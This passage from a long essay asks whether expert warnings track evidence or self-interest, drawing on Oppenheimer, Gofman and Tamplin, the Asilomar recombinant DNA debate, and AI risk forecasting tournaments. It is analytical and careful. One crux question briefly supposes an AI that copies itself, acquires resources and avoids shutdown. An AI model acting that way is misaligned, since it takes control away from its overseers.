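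In 1954 the AEC held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, citing his pre-war links to Communists and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb. It then withdrew his clearance. Wilson thought the hydrogen bomb had only worsened an older quarrel. He believed that Oppenheimer had already angered the Air Force with studies of how to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and that his enemies then used whatever grounds they could find.

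Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, so he lost mainly access and influence, which seem to have mattered to him. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, visitors had to leave his office whenever a classified call came in, and many people thought he enjoyed this display of privilege. Other government advisers learned from his case that officials could use old associations against them once their advice became unwelcome. After 1954, a cleared scientist's silence was therefore poor evidence that the scientist agreed with official policy.

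Less famous dissenters had less protection. Dannen found two official lists, apparently from 1945 and 1946, that sorted the Chicago petitioners into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. He concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few signers went on working on weapons, some because they couldn't get clearance and others because they still objected on moral grounds. Their absence would have left the weapons laboratories with fewer doubters.

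Physicists could also lose standing among their colleagues for supporting official policy. Teller testified against Oppenheimer at the hearing, and many physicists shunned him for it. Wilson had little to fear from the AEC because he refused all secret work after the war. When Lewis Strauss, who had chaired the AEC during the hearing, was nominated as secretary of commerce, Wilson joined other scientists in opposing him, and the Senate rejected Strauss in 1959.

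### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had isolated some of the first plutonium for the Manhattan Project, set up a biomedical division at Livermore in 1963 at the AEC's request to study the health effects of radiation. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American infants and fetuses. Arthur Tamplin, Gofman's colleague, checked the claim and concluded that the number was at most about 4,000. AEC officials were glad to see Sternglass refuted but wanted Tamplin to leave his own estimate out of the rebuttal, which he refused to do.

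Later that year Gofman and Tamplin calculated that if every American received the average radiation dose that federal guidelines allowed, about 16,000 more people would die of cancer each year. They soon doubled the figure and called for limits at least ten times stricter. The AEC replied, correctly, that nuclear power was exposing the public to far less than the guidelines allowed. Tamplin lost most of his staff and Gofman lost funding for his research on chromosomes, though officials denied that these were reprisals. Both men left Livermore within a few years.

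In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the permitted radiation dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and called the guideline unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin had overestimated the deaths, but they were right that the limit was too loose. They reached that conclusion while working for an agency that promoted nuclear power, and they lost their positions there because of it, so it was a clear statement against their own interest.

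Gofman's incentives changed after he helped found a group that campaigned against nuclear power in 1971, because his reputation came to depend on his warnings about radiation. In 1995 he argued that medical X-rays and other radiation had caused about three quarters of recent breast cancer cases in the United States, a figure that few specialists accepted. His losses at Livermore are a reason to take his 1969 warning seriously, but they don't support his 1995 claim, which he made after more than two decades as a campaigner.

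## Molecular biologists and recombinant DNA

Gofman grew more alarmed about radiation over the years, but many of the biologists who warned about genetic engineering in 1974 became less worried, and by 1977 they were lobbying against laws to control it. Like the AI lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, they had warned about their own work. Their reversal lets us examine whether experts stop warning because they have learned something or because warning has begun to harm their interests.

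In 1972 molecular biologists in California found that an enzyme cuts DNA leaving "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA the enzyme has cut. A researcher could now splice a gene from a virus or an animal into a small ring of bacterial DNA and put the ring into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, which would copy the gene every time it divided. Biologists call the spliced molecule recombinant DNA. They hoped that bacteria carrying it could make drugs such as insulin. They also feared that a bacterium carrying a harmful gene, for instance one from a virus that causes tumours, might infect a laboratory worker and then spread.

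### From a phone call to a set of rules

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. His graduate student Janet Mertz was going to do the experiment. When she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack called Berg to object. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he asked other scientists for their opinions and postponed the experiment that autumn.

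Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, soon made the technique much easier. In June 1973 Boyer described their results at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and published their letter in *Science*. The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would splice in DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed.

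About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger. These included secure laboratories and biological precautions, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

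The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a stormy hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had suggested that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city followed its advice and made the NIH guidelines binding. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977 after furious lobbying by biologists, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories.

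Congress never passed any such law. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH loosened its rules at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

### Who came to Asilomar, and what they left out

Berg chose the participants himself. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH during most of the dispute, lists them all in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. A few worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric, and 16 journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the scientists they were there for their expertise or their involvement in the research. Almost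 everyone who voted on the rules would therefore have to work under them or had colleagues who would.

The list includes four lawyers but no trade union or residents' group. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists couldn't wisely regulate the technique alone, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio".

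Mertz wasn't there either, although the controversy had begun with her experiment. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that she left for England after her doctorate to study tumour viruses by other methods, because she worried about the social and ethical effects of genetic engineering. This is only one case of attrition, but it removed someone who had thought about the dangers for longer than most of those who attended.

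The organisers confined the agenda to laboratory safety. They excluded human genetic engineering and deliberate abuse of the research, as the historian Charles Weiner pointed out (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). According to Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), nobody debated biological weapons, though the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme to develop them and members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it.

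The conference agenda also left out money. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the call for a pause. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the conference. Cobb argues that if the news had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

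This narrow agenda made the alarm much easier to withdraw. Once the danger was defined as an accident with *E. coli*, experts on *E. coli* could settle the matter. Their findings did not address weapons or whether anyone should alter human genes, which some critics had cared about all along.

### The case that evidence changed minds

The people who raised the alarm knew a great deal about genes but rather little about germs. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the panel that had proposed the most elaborate rules for a show of hands from those who had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic. The panel members sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little experience. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, later said, "Ignorance led to fear".

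If ignorance caused the alarm, specialist knowledge should have reduced it, and to a large extent it did. K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, came from a patient in the 1920s and had been kept in laboratories since. The experts at Falmouth judged that a piece of foreign DNA wouldn't make it dangerous. Biologists had also built weaker strains by then. In February 1978 Berg wrote in a draft public letter that more than 250 studies had used recombinant DNA with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". A team at the NIH then tested something close to the original fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into a weakened strain of *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported that the mice had not become infected.

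Evidence had also reduced concern earlier, before Congress or investors were involved. In January 1973 Berg helped organise a smaller meeting at Asilomar on the dangers of tumour viruses. The participants found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who had refused to share his own viruses unless the recipients took precautions, came away less worried about laboratory viruses. He was among the most cautious people in the field, so his reaction is hard to attribute to wishful thinking.

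Berg (1979) wrote to Senator Harrison Schmitt that the data, discussions and experience of the previous four years had persuaded him that the earlier concerns "are no longer warranted". He added that those who signed the 1974 letter had never been convinced of imminent danger and had only wanted the question examined before the work went ahead. The 1974 letter fits this description, since it asked for a pause until someone had evaluated the hazards. On this account, Berg dropped his concerns after the kind of evaluation the letter had requested.

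### The case that interests changed what scientists said

Historians who studied the politics of the dispute are less impressed. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that pressure from governments, corporations, scientists and parts of the public ended the controversy, rather than technical considerations. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote one of the first histories of the affair, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), is among the critics who think the scientists turned a social question into a technical one.

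Some of the reassuring evidence was already available at Asilomar in 1975, which makes it harder to attribute the later change in scientists' views to evidence alone. Anderson and a British colleague, William Smith, presented experiments there showing that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, but the conference adopted strict rules anyway. A possible reason is that the scientists needed to show the public that they could regulate themselves. Similar arguments prevailed in 1977, when they needed to persuade Congress that there was little to regulate. Fredrickson's more innocent explanation is that the debate at Asilomar moved too fast for people to absorb the calculations.

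The scientists feared outside control. On the last evening at Asilomar, one of the lawyers suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments, and this possibility worried participants for the rest of the discussion. Cobb thinks they accepted rules because they expected worse from the government. If so, fear of regulation made them more cautious in 1975 and less cautious in 1977. Such a motive can explain almost any behavior unless the explanation is limited to particular dates and people.

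Competition and money grew more important over the decade. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to sell the products of gene splicing. Yi describes an intense race to clone the insulin gene, in which researchers at Boyer's university broke the NIH rules. Berg told Schmitt that leading American scientists were so tired of the restrictions that some were moving their work to foreign laboratories. He complained that experiments had to go through months of review before they could start, and that local committees used up "scandalous amounts of time".

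### Testing both accounts against dates and people

Watson is the best example for those who suspect that self-interest shaped scientists' views of the risk. At the 1973 meeting, a Yale scientist said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the benefit of controlling cancer, and Watson objected that the people who died might have no part in the research. He signed the call for a pause in 1974. At Asilomar in February 1975, he demanded that the pause end without the restrictions the panel had proposed. Maxine Singer, another organiser, immediately stood up and asked what had changed in six months.

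Very little had changed in the science of safety. The Falmouth meeting and the bills in Congress were more than two years away, so Watson can't have been reacting to either. He had seen caution lead to a halt in promising experiments, and now to a complicated set of categories. The burden on him was heavy because he directed Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a centre of research on tumour viruses.

Watson may never have been very frightened of the technique. He had proposed the 1975 conference partly to keep the delay short, and at Asilomar he complained that nobody could measure the risks. That is a fair objection both to ranking the dangers in detail and to declaring the work safe. By 1977 he was calling the moratorium a "silly emotional response".

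Others turned against regulation in 1977, several of them before Falmouth. In January Hogness (1977), who had signed the 1974 letter, argued against a federal law. But he wanted the NIH guidelines to govern the research instead, so his letter doesn't show that he had stopped believing in the hazard. In June 137 delegates to that year's Gordon Conference wrote to Congress to oppose Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. They too could have opposed a licensing commission while still wanting precautions. Historians who assume that everyone who opposed legislation had stopped worrying about the research will exaggerate how fast concern declined.

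Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama fits the evidence account much better than Watson. A month after the 1974 letter, he sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he argued for tightening some of the restrictions and promised to stop some of his own experiments. In April 1977 he wrote to the director of the NIH, laying out the evidence for loosening the rules. This was also before Falmouth, but Curtiss had spent much of the time between building and testing a crippled strain of *E. coli*, so he had learned a lot at first hand. Looser rules would make his safe strain less necessary but would also give him more freedom in his own research, so his statement was only partly against his interest.

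Berg's letters suggest that evidence changed what the scientists believed, while politics affected whether they said so publicly. On 13 September 1977, Berg sent four drafts of a joint public statement to Daniel Nathans, who had also signed the 1974 letter (Berg 1977). He had just heard that Kennedy was withdrawing his bill, and wrote that if the other bills failed too, "our public statement would be unnecessary". Someone who only wanted to correct a scientific mistake would have published the correction whatever Congress did. In February 1978 Nathans approved a version, which he called timely, and suggested leaving out a reference to public anxiety (Nathans 1978). Kennedy's bill died, and the scientists never published the statement.

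This shows why Berg wanted to speak and when, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved what he planned to say. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for his change of mind. Yi reports that Stanford's biochemists criticised the university's patent, and Berg helped to found a biotechnology company only in 1980, after he had changed his mind. He had a different stake, because by 1977 he was racing around the country to speak at city councils and public forums and had little time left for research. Believing that the danger was small would have been a great relief to him, and Akerlof and Dickens would expect self-persuasion in that situation. In the 1979 letter he went beyond the evidence about *E. coli* and called government intrusion a greater danger to society than the research.

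At Asilomar, the panel on animal viruses proposed letting most experiments go ahead with moderate precautions. Lewis alone dissented, in a minority report that asked for safer carriers first. Fredrickson describes Lewis as the person who kept most steadily to his convictions "against a popular tide". Other scientists with the same employer and similar training disagreed with him, so neither his employer nor his training can have decided his position.

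Robert Sinsheimer and Erwin Chargaff stayed worried longer than most. Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, thought it might be dangerous to move genes between bacteria and higher organisms, which evolution had kept apart, and wanted to confine such work to a few secure laboratories. Chargaff, whose work had helped Watson and his colleagues find the structure of DNA, wrote to *Science* in 1976 to ask whether anyone had the right to tamper irreversibly with the results of millions of years of evolution. Neither man's career depended on recombinant DNA, so they could go on worrying without putting their careers at risk. But they were also worried about something the Falmouth meeting hadn't examined. Since either fact could explain why they stayed worried, their cases are poor evidence for either explanation.

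A fairer test would involve people who shared the narrow fear of a laboratory accident but had nothing to gain from gene splicing. The infectious disease specialists at Falmouth come closest, and they were reassuring. Britain is another comparison, because its advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory staff, who had good reason to care about infection. British policy differed from American policy until 1978 and then became similar. The union members may have found the evidence convincing, or the government may have overridden them because it worried about falling behind other countries.

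Evidence was probably the main reason biologists changed their minds on the narrow question of accidents. Their interests better explain when they announced the change, how strongly they stated it, and why Watson announced it so early.

### Whether the safety record vindicates them

None of the accidents that people imagined at Asilomar is known to have happened. The scientists who said the danger was small were right, at least about ordinary laboratory work. They could still have been right for bad reasons, because a successful debunking argument doesn't make a belief false. Even if a scientist would have declared the technique safe in 1977 whatever the data looked like, because the paperwork had become unbearable, the next fifty years would look the same.

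The safety record available in 1977 was also weaker than it sounded. If each study had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, 250 studies would still have passed without incident about 78 percent of the time, yet that risk would have been too high for a field about to run many thousands of experiments. Cancer takes years or decades to appear, so four years without incident were little evidence against the original fear of cancer. Laboratories had also followed precautions during those years, so the record was less informative about what would have happened without them. The biological argument that K-12 does badly outside the laboratory was a much better reason for confidence than the absence of accidents. The decades since 1980, with far more experiments under looser rules, have provided stronger evidence.

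The good record also doesn't prove that the original warning was a mistake. Fredrickson argues that anyone judging the conference should ignore the lack of disasters afterward, because the participants couldn't have known there would be none. The pause lasted about seven months and affected only some experiments. A delay that small was worth accepting to find out whether a new organism could cause an epidemic, even if the answer turned out to be no. Baltimore, looking back for Distillations, thought that things "would have been a lot worse" if the scientists had kept quiet.

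The opponents of regulation also made a prediction, which has held up less well. Berg told Schmitt that any law on recombinant DNA research, "whether federal, state or local", could cripple important work. Cambridge had already passed such a law, and Scheffler (2025), who studied the Boston area's biotechnology companies, concludes that the events after Asilomar helped the commercial industry develop rather than hindering it. The Cambridge law mostly copied the NIH guidelines, so it didn't test the effects of anything as drastic as Kennedy's commission. Still, at about the time the scientists decided that the bacteria were less dangerous than they had thought, they seem to have overestimated the harm from local rules.

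### Fifty years later

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The organisers had invited the kinds of people who were missing the first time, including social scientists, activists, Indigenous representatives and many young researchers. The participants discussed biological weapons at length. The group was too varied to vote on a single set of rules, so it published 27 separate appeals, each supported by at least a tenth of those present. Cobb noticed that participants still largely avoided debating human genetic engineering and experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had wanted to discuss the virus experiments.

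Historians used the anniversary to question the older story that praised scientists for restraining themselves. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern their own work, more than any rules it produced. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did this research in the 1970s that they could more or less keep it under control. He now believes that researchers shouldn't be the only ones to decide.

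Dozens of leading biologists have since warned against building "mirror life", microbes whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. People might have no defence against them. Cobb thinks people should argue about a technology before anyone can make money from it, and the warning about mirror life came that early. If some of its signers change their minds in a few years, it should be easier than it was with Watson and Berg to check what they had learned by then and whether they had acquired financial stakes.

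## Forecasts checked against events

Forecasts allow a more direct test of bias than the letters and dates historians used to work out why the biologists of the 1970s changed their minds, because forecasters commit to a number before anyone knows the answer. If a job or a circle of friends distorts a group's beliefs about AI, the group's forecasts should tend to miss in one direction. Safety researchers who exaggerate should predict more harm than occurs, and companies seeking investment should promise new abilities sooner than they arrive. One miss proves little, since a sudden burst of progress would make even unbiased forecasters guess too low.

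### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. Slightly more than half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and later debated them in mixed teams and forecast again.

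The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Some questions ran to 2100, too late to base prizes on the outcome, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median estimates:

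| What AI might cause | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's estimates much.

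Much of this gap probably existed before the tournament began. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader pointed out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The same reader noted that nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 0.55 percent, while superforecasters put it at 0.074 percent. The disagreement over AI was much larger in percentage points but nearly the same as a ratio. Nuclear specialists have no AI company or AI safety funder to please. Specialists in any danger may know more about it than other people, or may have chosen to study it because it already frightened them.

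People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Working in AI safety gives people no reason to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war, so the pattern more likely reflects a general outlook, such as a belief that civilisation is fragile.

Karger and colleagues also suspect confirmation bias, because the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They think people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. But the argument for catastrophe is mostly about systems that didn't exist in 2022, so someone who accepted it for good reasons would also have expected little to go wrong by 2024.

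The participants who believed advanced AI is dangerous overestimated how much long-run risk the other participants would see in it. They had probably spent a lot of time with people who agreed with them.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from the experts. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given that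 a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

On each of these four questions, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they should count as little more than one. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally should now think the experts more likely to have the better understanding of AI progress, by a factor that is probably much closer to four than to the 65 that independent questions would have given.

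The experts' advantage on AI might also come from expecting fast change in general. On green technology, everyone was too optimistic, and the experts were more so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. People may go into a field partly because they expect it to move quickly, as AI Impacts suggested about researchers who specialise in AGI.

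Across all the subjects, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

The institute examined whether good short-term forecasters held particular views about extinction. The correlation between their accuracy and every long-term risk estimate was close to zero, so siding with the participants who had been right so far can't settle the disagreement over AI.

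### Why argument didn't close the gap

When the tournament's results came out in July 2023, some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk and couldn't have absorbed them among dozens of other questions. The institute had already run a follow-up that could test this, in which a smaller group worked only on AI in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

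The researchers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while the concerned group spent a median of 31. Members of opposing camps held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

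Eight weeks of discussion did very little to change the two groups' forecasts. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how seriously politicians and the public were taking AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

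Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two camps understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. This counts against the idea that sceptics are unworried only because they haven't read enough.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average across both possible answers.

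That is a surprisingly small effect for such an alarming discovery. The sceptics said they distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations, so the finding should raise their estimates. But someone who starts at a tenth of a percent can raise their estimate several times over and still be far below 20 percent.

The two camps agreed about much else. Both saw around a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking. The concerned group saw a 40 percent chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance. The two groups differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

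This disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. It isn't obvious that salary led anyone to either starting point, although people who hold the second are much more likely to want a job in AI safety.

In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader argued that the concerned side had more reason to be biased, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. The argument has some merit, but superforecasters have a reason for bias too. They earned their reputation partly by resisting dramatic predictions, and to join the concerned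 side they would have to accept that this habit fails them on the most important question anyone has asked them.

Both camps said one of the most informative things they could learn was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect trusted peers to respond to new evidence. It could also be conformity, and their project couldn't separate the two explanations.

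### The forecasts that AI overtook

Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its early results fit poorly with theories that attribute beliefs to jobs. The institute compared economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on each question about AI progress. The groups differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance would produce about 20. Only 20 of the panel's industry experts worked at five of the leading AI companies, so the comparisons could have missed a difference specific to those companies.

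In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

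The panel's question about the overall pace of progress is harder to interpret. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would pick each as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23 percent to pick rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but critics replied that a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure of a win. The institute agreed and corrected its report.

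Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress. The institute defended the question, arguing in part that panellists only had to choose the closest match. One of its researchers said some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The wording may still have led panellists to predict more progress, but when the experts were wrong on questions with checkable answers, they usually underestimated progress.

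In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts from several groups against 18 months of events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the result supports his own view, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also criticised his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and it scored 94 percent that September.

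A survey of people who were already alarmed offers a more direct test of bias. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and its newsletter. Three quarters of them gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. If alarm had distorted their view of the technology, they should have expected too much of it. Epoch AI analysed the results and found that their forecasts were close on most tests of ability, and too low more often than too high.

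| Forecasters | Question | Median or stated forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | Score on fixing real software problems, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Score on cybersecurity contests, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
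| AI Digest respondents | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | around 2054 | September 2026 |

The respondents most clearly overestimated how worried other people would become. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the strongest believers in AI risk made a similar mistake about their fellow participants. People in an alarmed community seem to misjudge other people more than AI itself.

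### Whether insiders exaggerate

Leaders of AI companies have sometimes promised new abilities too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists forecasts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of things that would happen by 2025 but didn't happen in time. For example, Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year. By August 2026 the site had settled only five forecasts, chosen from the most prominent it could find, and it counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss.

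Todd's way of scoring company leaders' forecasts is more useful for deciding how much to discount them. He found that when a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. AI researchers' median date for solving a famous mathematical problem was off by almost three decades. Someone who dismissed the leaders as salesmen and relied on the researchers or superforecasters instead would have been much further off.

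Some of the most worried former insiders also predicted faster progress than occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares so that he could criticise the company, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. They were grading their own forecast, but they published a result that counted against it. Their revenue forecast was too low. They expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

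The charge that insiders exaggerate is slightly true of their forecasts about speed. Their errors lean in the direction that self-interest predicts, but other people made larger errors in the opposite direction. Those errors don't necessarily reflect bias either. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who predicted a pace between the old and new trends made a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. If progress had returned to its earlier pace, the same insiders would have seemed to be exaggerating out of self-interest, even though they would have been just as honest.

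### From speed to danger

A good record of forecasting how fast AI will progress is only weak evidence that someone is right about its danger. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent, for AI alone, to 1 percent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. So even when both groups assumed AGI would arrive, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption.

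Most of the disagreement is about what goals very capable AI would have and whether people could control it. Test scores measure neither, so an engineer could predict next year's models accurately and still be wrong about both.

Waiting a few years won't do much to show whose forecasts were better. If AI has not killed a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.003, because they gave that outcome a 99.99 percent chance and the AI experts gave it 99.65 percent. A catastrophe on that scale by then would favour the experts by a factor of 35.

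Forecasters can be tested on smaller steps towards harm. The AI Digest respondents gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI says the respondents underestimated how much AI could help people without expert training. But a company's risk rating measures what a model could help someone do, and is weak evidence of whether anyone will do it. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026.

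The insiders' record removes one reason for ignoring them. Until recently, a sceptic could reasonably say that people who were always wrong about how fast AI would improve were probably wrong about its dangers too. That argument now applies more strongly to the people who predicted slow progress, but it is no better a reason to dismiss their views on the dangers.

### Who becomes a forecaster

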